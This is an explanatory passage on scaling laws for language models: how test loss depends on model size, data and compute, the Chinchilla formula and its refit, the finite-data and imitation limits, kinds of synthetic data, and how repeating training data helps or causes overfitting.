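# Scaling laws for learning from limited data, and whether synthetic data removes the limit on learning from human text

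## What do scaling laws measure, and when is learning limited by data?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the size of a model's errors from the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Developers of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, depend on these formulas because a large training run costs too much to repeat. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they intend to build. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that errors shrank along smooth curves, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

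To stay on such a curve, a model needs more fresh data as it grows. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is finite. Researchers therefore want to know how good a model can get from a fixed amount of human text, and whether model-generated text can make up for the shortage.

### Learning from examples with answers

Supervised learning is learning from examples that include the right answer. Suppose a letting agent wants to predict the rent of a flat from its floor area. She records the floor areas and rents of twenty flats, writes down the formula rent = a × area + b, and adjusts a and b until the formula gives roughly the right rent for all twenty. She can then use the formula to predict the rents of other flats. The floor areas are the inputs, the rents are the labels, and a and b, the numbers that training adjusts, are the parameters. A language model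 learns in the same way, but with billions of parameters instead of two.

Somebody usually has to collect the labels, for example by looking up the rents, but text already contains its own. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and the label is the next word, "chocolate". The same sentence also supplies "really" as the label for "I", and "like" as the label for "I really". The labels are the text shifted by one place, so any document provides labeled examples without anyone having to annotate it. Predicting the next word in this way is called next-token prediction, and the long first stage of training that consists of it is called pretraining.

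A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. Kaplan and colleagues split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

### Scoring the predictions

A language model does not name a single next token. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability: zero for a probability of 1, and larger without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average penalty per token is the cross-entropy, in units called nats. If a model gave the last three words of Raschka's sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the calculation would run:

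−ln 0.2 = 1.61;  −ln 0.5 = 0.69;  −ln 0.1 = 2.30

cross-entropy = (1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.53 nats per token

Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the cross-entropy. Here it is about 4.6, the same uncertainty as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as equivalent, and they always rank models in the same order because perplexity rises whenever cross-entropy does.

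The important figure is the test loss, a model's average cross-entropy on unseen text from the same source as its training text. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens to measure it. Performance on the training text is a poor guide because a model can overfit, which means learning the peculiarities of its examples at the expense of the pattern behind them. With twenty parameters instead of two, the letting agent could fit a curve exactly through all twenty rents and still misprice the twenty-first flat. Overfitting becomes a danger when a model trains for many epochs, or full passes, over the same text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models overfit faster on repeated data than smaller ones do.

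Test loss depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so two losses are comparable only when they use the same text and tokenizer. The loss cannot reach zero, because what a person writes next is partly unpredictable. Scaling-law formulas usually include a constant, called the irreducible loss, to account for this unpredictability.

### Running out of compute, or of text

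Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it by counting. To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Repeated tokens count every time.

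The curves that link these quantities to test loss are power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a given factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that when neither data nor compute was in short supply, the loss varied as the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076. Each doubling of the model then multiplies the loss by 0.95, so halving the loss takes about thirteen doublings, or a model some 9,000 times larger. A power law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extrapolate. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because the slope can differ from one range to another.

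A power law in one quantity holds only while the others are plentiful. When Kaplan and colleagues enlarged the model but kept the dataset fixed, or the reverse, the gains shrank. The problem a developer faces depends on which quantity runs short.

Training is compute-limited when the compute budget runs out before the text does. The developer then doesn't need to repeat any text, but has to decide how to divide the budget between a larger model and more text. Training is data-limited when the text runs out first. For example, a single pass of a 1-billion-parameter model over 500 million tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Lovelace and colleagues ran one comparison with that much text and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly seven times what the single pass needs. The surplus can be used for more epochs or a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues argue that data has now replaced compute as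 the bottleneck in language modelling generally, and that the shortage is worst in specialised areas such as mathematics, code and languages with little written text.

### From loss to ability

People want correct answers from a language model, but test loss does not count them. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and report accuracy, the share the model gets right. Accuracy can change quite differently from loss. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) explains why. If the loss on each token of an answer is L, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L). If an answer has five tokens and all must be right, the chance of getting it right is about that number to the fifth power.

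| Loss per token (nats) | Chance that one token is right | Chance that a five-token answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 14% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% |

The loss halves from each row to the next. Accuracy on the long answer starts near zero and then climbs steeply, which can look like an ability appearing suddenly when plotted against model size. The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but the calculation matches what they observed. On arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models seemed to improve abruptly with size when an answer counted only if every digit was right. The same outputs improved gradually when scored by the number of wrong digits. More than 92% of the sudden abilities that earlier researchers had reported on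 BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two measures, both all-or-nothing.

Scoring does not explain every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, instead of by accuracy. Performance was still no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also found that when models learned addition, training runs that differed only in their random starting point fell into two clusters, even under a continuous error score.

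A falling loss does not always bring a steady gain on a given task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, as the loss improved, scores were noisy, stayed flat, changed suddenly, or fell at some point. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted S-shaped curves to the accuracy of smaller models on twelve popular benchmarks, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by about two percentage points on average.

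Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks, and some from the training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues held the mixture of training data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed for that forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho showed that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they share the same pretraining data, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. So a lower test loss is good evidence of a better model within one recipe and weaker evidence across recipes, but it is a poor predictor of any single score.

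Reinforcement learning after pretraining further weakens the connection between pretraining loss and capability. It trains a model on its own attempts and strengthens those that score well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this later stage does not affect pretraining loss. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 even had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same measurements.

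OpenAI's record over several years shows the same gap. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models on held-out code fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, before the pace rose to about 0.156 a year. Its models still became more capable during the slow period. Zvi Mowshowitz infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. He also notes that the company changed tokenizers over the years and used a small test set, so the exact slopes deserve some caution.

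Pretraining loss is still relevant to the finished model. In the experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

### Two limits on learning from people

A model's loss and its ability do not always improve together, so a shortage of human data raises two separate worries. One example is a model that learns chess by predicting the next move in written records of games between club players.

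A few hundred games contain too few positions for the model to learn how club players choose their moves. Adding parameters helps only up to a point, because the records lack the information the model needs. The finite-data limit is the lowest test loss that a training method can reach on a fixed dataset, however large the model.

Now suppose the supply of games is endless. The test loss falls to the irreducible loss, which is above zero only because club players may choose different moves in the same position. The model then predicts their moves as well as possible. If it chooses each move as often as they would, it plays like a club player and makes the same kinds of blunders. This level of ability is the imitation limit, which a model reaches when it exactly reproduces the behaviour of its human examples. More records of club games would not raise the limit.

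The limits also need different measurements. Test loss on human records shows the finite-data limit directly. Testing whether a model has passed the imitation limit requires counting games won or problems solved, because test loss treats even a brilliant move as a bad prediction whenever the human in the record played a different one.

### What "synthetic data" covers

Synthetic data is training data that a model or program produces, rather than data that people wrote or recorded. A model that produces it is called the generator. Synthetic data covers three practices, which differ in where the content comes from.

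Some synthetic data is made by rewriting human documents. For example, a generator might restate an encyclopaedia article on tides as a textbook passage or as questions and answers. The wording is new, but the subject matter comes from the original document.

A generator can also write without a source document. For example, developers might prompt it for essays about tides and add everything it writes to the training set of another model or of the generator itself. This is unchecked output, because nothing outside the generator separates true statements from false ones. Its content comes from what the generator has already learned, including its mistakes.

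Checked data is generated data that has been judged by a verifier, which is anything that applies a standard from outside the generator. For example, a model can write a hundred versions of a computer program, and developers keep those that pass a set of tests. A model can also propose proofs, and a proof checker rejects the invalid ones. Self-play also produces checked data, because a system generates training data by playing a game against itself and the rules of the game determine who won.

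The claim that synthetic data removes the limit on learning from human text has two meanings. For the finite-data limit, it means that training on a fixed stock of human text plus generated data gives a lower test loss on human text than the same training method could reach with a model of any size on the human text alone. For the imitation limit, it means that a model becomes better at a task than the people whose examples it learned from. Either claim could be true of one kind of synthetic data and false of another.

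## How does test loss depend on model size and dataset size?

The first two major studies of scaling laws for language models reached different conclusions about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. The formula from the second study also gives a value for the finite-data limit.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. When data was the only constraint, test loss was proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.095, so doubling the data multiplied the loss by 0.94. They advised using most additional compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

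Other developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind re-examined how best to split compute between model size and dataset size. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split by varying the length of training at fixed model sizes, by varying model size at fixed compute budgets, and by fitting a formula to all the final losses. All three methods suggested that model and dataset should grow in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. The first two methods gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per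 parameter.

Chinchilla, a model trained to test this result, used about the same training compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model. Partway through a long run, the learning rate has not fallen as far as it would have in a run planned to end at that point, so the loss is higher and training on less data looks worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this helped bias the earlier advice towards large models. They also compared the two recommendations at a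 budget of 10²¹ operations, and their 2.8-billion-parameter model finished with a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model based on the earlier rule.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also have to pay to run the finished model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many now train small models at much higher ratios because small models are cheaper to run. This uses up the available text even faster.

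### The three-term formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their losses has become the standard scaling law for language models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the test loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants chosen to fit the results. With the published values, the formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

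E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor that knew the true probability of every possible next token.

Because its size is limited, even the best possible model with N parameters has a test loss A/N^α higher than the ideal predictor's.

The term B/D^β is the loss added by limited data, which is the gap in loss between the trained model and the best possible model of the same size. Hoffmann and colleagues derived this term for a single pass over the data, so it covers the effects of both the finite sample of text and the finite number of training steps.

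The formula accounts for Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. Chinchilla's smaller size adds about 0.03 nats to the second term, but its extra training text takes about 0.09 nats off the third. Its predicted loss is therefore 1.94, about 0.06 lower than Gopher's.

It also gives the best split of a compute budget. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can increase N only by reducing D. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives:

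best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β));  best D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Here C is compute. If α and β are equal, model size and dataset size both grow as the square root of C. The published exponents are nearly equal, so model size grows as about C^0.45 and dataset size as about C^0.55.

### Correcting the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit at the research group Epoch AI. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart. The position of each point gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to these points produced different constants:

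L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They traced the difference to two mistakes. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this.

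The original constants also conflicted with the paper's own advice, because they implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants imply about 20, which supports that advice and matches both the paper's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

E rises by 0.13, about four times its standard error of 0.03, and β rises from 0.28 to 0.37. B becomes five times larger, but its standard error is 1,293, so the new value is very rough. B is hard to estimate because it is the value the data term would have after training on a single token, far fewer than any run used, and a small change in β changes B a lot.

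### The finite-data limit

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of text and can afford a model of any size. As N grows towards infinity, A/N^α shrinks to zero and the other two terms stay where they are:

L(∞, D) = E + B/D^β

This is the finite-data limit for training in a single pass. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, D^0.28 is about 2,517, so the published constants give:

1.69 + 410.7/2,517 = 1.69 + 0.163 = 1.85 nats per token

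Chinchilla's own predicted loss is 1.94. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would improve on it by only about 0.08.

| Training tokens | Data term, Hoffmann and colleagues | Limit | Data term, Besiroglu and colleagues | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.85 | 0.075 | 1.89 |
| 15 trillion | 0.084 | 1.77 | 0.032 | 1.85 |
| 300 trillion | 0.036 | 1.73 | 0.011 | 1.83 |

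The middle row is close to the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, which is 11.9 times as much with the published constants and 6.7 times with the refit. Cutting the term to a quarter takes the square of that factor, about 141 times the original data with the published constants and 44 times with the refit. With the refit, extra data brings the loss toward E faster, but E is higher, so there is less loss to remove. Going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers the limit by 0.05 nats with the published constants and by 0.02 with the refit.

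These differences are small next to a total loss of about 1.8, but most of that total is E, which no training can remove. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the loss above such a floor would be a more meaningful score, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a large gain in quality. Going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens removes more than half of the loss above E under either set of constants.

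The limit does not depend on this particular formula. Kaplan and colleagues used an equation with no E in it:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

N_c, D_c and the two exponents are fitted constants. With an infinitely large model, the loss is (D_c/D)^α_D, which is above zero for any finite dataset. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" uses this form because no model was expected to reach the entropy of text from a fixed amount of data. The value of this minimum loss depends on how the model is trained, including how often it repeats the text.

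### Why the data term follows a power law

The exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 are lower than statisticians would expect from a simple model. When a model has a fixed number of quantities to estimate, its excess error usually shrinks as 1/D or 1/√D, which are exponents of 1 and 0.5. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) conjectured that exponents this low require data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something left to learn. He then built what he considered the simplest model that behaves this way.

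In Hutter's model, the world contains an endless list of separate facts, and each example shows one of them. Fact number i appears with probability θ_i. The learner memorises every fact it sees and never forgets, but it cannot guess a fact it has not seen. It therefore makes an error on the next example only if that example shows a new fact. For any one fact, the chance of missing it in n examples and then meeting it is θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n. Adding these up gives the expected error:

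error after n examples = Σ θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n

How fast the error falls with more examples depends on how common each fact is. If there were only 1,000 facts, all equally common, the error would fall exponentially, and the learner would know nearly all of them after 10,000 examples. Real data usually has a few very common items and many rare ones. Zipf's law describes this pattern, with an item's frequency falling as a power of its rank. Suppose the i-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+a), where a is positive.

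After n examples, the learner has probably seen the facts that appear more often than once in n examples, and has missed most of the rarer ones. The boundary is at the rank k where the frequency is about 1/n:

1/k^(1+a) ≈ 1/n, so k ≈ n^(1/(1+a))

The error is roughly the combined frequency of all the facts beyond rank k. That sum is proportional to 1/k^a, so:

error ∝ 1/k^a ≈ 1/n^(a/(1+a))

The error falls as a power of the number of examples, n, with exponent a/(1+a). If a = 1, the second fact is a quarter as common as the first, the third is a ninth as common, and the error falls as 1/√n. The learner is then wrong about 7% of the time after 100 examples and about 0.7% after 10,000. Each new example is more likely to repeat a familiar fact than to reveal one of the rare facts that still cause errors.

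The learner in this model has unlimited memory, so it corresponds to a model of infinite size. It makes errors only on facts missing from its data. When Hutter added noise to the labels, the loss also had a constant floor, which plays the same role as E.

Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning. A language model can often work out something it has never seen from related examples, which his learner cannot do. The "facts" also cannot simply be words. An exponent of 0.28 requires *a* to be about 0.39, but *a* is close to zero for word frequencies in ordinary text, which would make the error hardly fall.

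The same picture also predicts how loss depends on model size. If a model has room for only the N most common facts, the share it misses is proportional to 1/N^a. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) recounts how Michaud and colleagues derived both exponents this way. The published data exponent of 0.28 implies a model-size exponent of 0.39, fairly near the fitted 0.34. The refit's data exponent of 0.37 implies a model-size exponent of 0.58, far from the fitted 0.35. The theory therefore looks weaker when tested against the refit constants, which are the better set.

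Dębowski derives the power law under broader assumptions. He starts from Zipf's law, works out how quickly new items appear as a text gets longer, then calculates how much new information each further stretch contains. Using a measured property of real text, the derivation gives a data exponent of 0.2. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.095, but their formula has no separate constant for irreducible loss, so the two exponents do not describe quite the same curve.

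There is also evidence that rare items are not the main cause in next-token prediction. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studied artificial data built from layers of rules, with some rules much more common than others. When networks learned to classify this data, their error eventually fell with Hutter's exponent, a/(1+a). When they learned to predict the next token, the frequencies of the rules affected the details of the curve but not its eventual rate of decline.

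Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, attribute the slow improvement to context instead. Earlier words help to predict the next one, but the connection weakens with distance. A model can use a distant word only if its training data contains enough text to distinguish a real connection from coincidence. Their argument combines two properties of a text:

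- The correlation between two tokens falls as 1/n^c, where n is the distance between them.
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its minimum as 1/n^g.

With D tokens of training data, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D. The model can therefore detect correlations out to the distance n where 1/n^c ≈ 1/√D, which is n ≈ D^(1/(2c)). The uncertainty that remains at that distance is the excess loss:

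excess loss ∝ 1/n^g = 1/D^(g/(2c))

If c were 1, four times as much text would double the length of context the model could use. Cagnetta and colleagues measured c and g on two collections, one of short children's-style stories and one of Wikipedia articles. With nothing adjusted to fit, the formula closely matched the learning curves of two types of language model trained on them. This is the most direct evidence so far that the exponent comes from the text. However, they had to estimate g from the losses of trained models, because there are too many possible contexts to count. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach. They expect this assumption to fail for simpler methods, such as shallow networks, so the training method still matters.

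*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2024) treats examples as points on a d-dimensional surface, where a model predicts new points from their neighbours. Halving the distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many points, so loss falls slowly when d is large, and the exponent of the scaling law is inversely proportional to d. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) notes that the theory distinguishes this resolution-limited regime from a variance-limited one, where error comes mainly from the randomness of the sample.

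### How far to trust the constants

E is the predicted loss for a model with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, so its value is an extrapolation. The largest Chinchilla experiments used about 500 billion tokens, and the last row of the table above extends the curve to 300 trillion, 600 times as many. The two sets of constants describe largely the same training runs, but their predictions differ more outside the range of the experiments. At 100 billion tokens, which is inside that range, the predicted limit for an infinitely large model is 2.03 with one set and 2.01 with the other. At 300 trillion tokens, the two predictions differ by 0.10.

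The true curve may also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of curvature in how the best model size grew with compute, but left it out of the formula. Kaplan and colleagues used the loss where two of their trends met, about 1.7 nats per token, as a rough estimate of the entropy of text. They warned that the model size and dataset size at that point could each be wrong by a factor of ten. Their estimate also used a different tokenizer and different text, so its closeness to 1.69 does not independently confirm that figure.

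The constants also depend on data quality. Subramanyam and colleagues represent quality as a number Q between 0 and 1 and replace the data term with B/(D^β Q^γ), where γ is another fitted constant. Poor data then acts like a smaller quantity of good data. For example, in a task with yes-or-no labels, randomly flipping 10% of the labels makes the dataset equivalent to a clean one about 64% as large. They tested the formula by adding noise to text for translation and language modelling, and it predicted the losses well.

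Real differences in quality are harder to reduce to one number. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web dataset, produced by filtering, deduplicating or rewriting it in different ways. All five constants in the scaling law changed across versions. In the reported fits, β ranged from about 0.15 to 0.34 and E from 0.05 to 1.53. An E of 0.05 would mean that an ideal predictor typically gives the correct next token a probability of 95%, which is hard to believe of ordinary web text. The constants also depended on the choice of test text, which probably explains some of the spread. Even so, E is better understood as a number that makes the curve fit than as a measurement of how unpredictable language is.

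A higher β, which makes the loss fall faster with more data, tended to come with a higher B, which raises the loss at the start. As a result, the loss curves for different datasets often crossed, and the best dataset for a small model was not always the best for a large one. At the same compute budget, the ideal number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182 between datasets. Ardalani and colleagues also found that neither the geometric theory nor the theories based on Zipf's law consistently predicted how a filter would change the exponents.

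Training methods can also change the formula's constants. Hoffmann and colleagues encouraged later researchers to look for methods with higher exponents, and Lovelace and colleagues found that repeating data hurts performance more or less depending on how strongly training penalizes large parameter values. The formula supports the claim that, for a given dataset and training method, increasing model size eventually stops helping. The loss at which this happens may differ between methods, so neither 1.69 nor 1.82 nats is necessarily the lowest loss any learner could reach.

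## What does repeating the same data add?

The limits calculated so far assume that a model reads each token once. A developer who runs out of text but not compute can train for more epochs. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured what the extra epochs add. They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. Most of the text came from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The expanded journal version, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), gives the full derivation of their formula.

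### The value of a repeated token

In one comparison, models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. One model never repeated data, and another read the same 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. Smaller models' performance on 19 language tasks also didn't drop significantly when they trained on the same data for up to about four epochs.

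To turn such results into a formula, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. If U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and each pass loses a share δ of its value, the total value is:

D′ = U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^R]

D′ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much. A smooth curve approximates the sum:

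D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

The constant R\* sets how quickly repeats lose value. Its best-fit value was 15.39, so each pass is worth about 94% of the one before. D′ replaces D in the three-term scaling law.

Suppose a developer has 1 trillion unique tokens and trains for four epochs, which means three repeats. In trillions of tokens:

D′ = 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 1 + 15.39 × 0.177 = 3.73

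The model processes 4 trillion tokens and learns as much as it would from 3.73 trillion fresh ones. With more repeats, the exponential shrinks towards zero and D′ approaches 1 + 15.39 = 16.39 trillion tokens. The last column below gives the data term of the loss, using the constants Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for C4.

| Epochs | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective data (trillions) | Data term (nats) |
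|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.054 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.6 | 0.038 |
| 40 | 40 | 15.2 | 0.033 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16.4 | 0.032 |

Training for four epochs gives about 60% of the improvement that repetition can provide. By the 40th epoch, a repeated token is worth about 8% as much as a new one.

The ceiling depends heavily on R\*, which varies with the data and training recipe. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to their own runs and got 7.8. When they refitted it to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, with a better baseline, they got 23.8. The ceiling for 1 trillion tokens could therefore be from about 9 trillion to 25 trillion. The 1 trillion tokens in this example are also far more unique text than any of these experiments used.

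### When repetition does harm

Training for too many epochs can make a model worse, although the effective-data formula predicts only that extra epochs eventually stop helping. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 epochs, the loss fell and then began rising partway through the run. Excess parameters also hurt, even after a single epoch. On 100 million tokens, models with more than 2 billion parameters finished with a much higher loss than models with 200 million to 1 billion.

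Muennighoff and colleagues removed most runs that overfit before fitting their formula, arguing that a developer can easily avoid overfitting by stopping earlier or using a smaller model. That is reasonable advice for a single run, but a formula fitted without most of those runs is a poor guide to how many epochs to plan.

Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting instead. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law has one new constant, P:

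L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens the same as new ones. The fourth term adds a penalty for each repeat, proportional to the number of parameters per unique token. With the standard training settings, P was 0.023.

For example, a model with 500 million parameters and 500 million unique tokens has an N/U of 1, so each repeat adds 0.023 nats. The first two terms of the law do not change with the number of epochs, so the table leaves them out.

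| Epochs | Data term (nats) | Overfitting penalty (nats) | Sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The loss is lowest after seven or eight epochs. On the same text, a model with 250 million parameters would do best with about 12 epochs, and one with 1 billion parameters would do best with four or five. A larger model has more capacity to memorise the text, so it overfits sooner.

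On runs with more than one epoch, the one-constant law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A four-constant version of the law explained 99%. In that version, doubling the number of repeats roughly triples the penalty. The penalty laws also fitted better than the effective-data formula on the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues, which Lovelace and colleagues had not used to design the laws.

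### A larger model or more epochs?

The two laws lead to opposite recommendations for using spare compute. Muennighoff and colleagues discounted excess parameters in the same way as repeated tokens, and in their fit the parameters lost value about three times as fast, so they recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond a compute budget that depends on the amount of text, a developer should use a larger model and fewer epochs.

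Lovelace and colleagues tested each law by training the model it recommended. The results below are for 500 million unique tokens and two compute budgets. The Chinchilla law treats repeated tokens as new. The last row uses the four-constant penalty law.

| Law | Choice at 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity | Choice at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
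| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million parameters, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million parameters, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

At the smaller compute budget, the three laws led to almost equally good models. Doubling the budget improved the result under the penalty law but worsened it under both older laws. The winning model was nearly twice as large as any that Lovelace and colleagues used to fit their law, so this was a fairly demanding test.

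They traced the disagreement to the baseline. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the basic constants of their law from Chinchilla's published results on C4 instead of fitting them to their own runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among their single-epoch runs, which repeat no data, while constants refitted to those runs explained 99%. With the better baseline, the discount on excess parameters almost vanished, and the older law also recommended larger models and fewer epochs.

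One result supports the earlier advice. Muennighoff and colleagues used equal compute to train two models on 25 billion unique tokens, one with 6.3 billion parameters for 9.7 epochs and one with 8.7 billion for 7.1 epochs. The smaller model reached a slightly lower loss, 2.359 against 2.376. The two findings may be compatible, because overfitting is a much smaller danger when a model has fewer parameters per unique token. The larger of these models had only 0.35, while the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the other test had 4.4.

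### Repeating only part of the data

So far, every document has been repeated equally often. Real datasets also contain accidental copies, because the programs that remove duplicates miss some. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the damage with models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, but they ranged from a large set repeated a few times to a tiny set repeated thousands of times.

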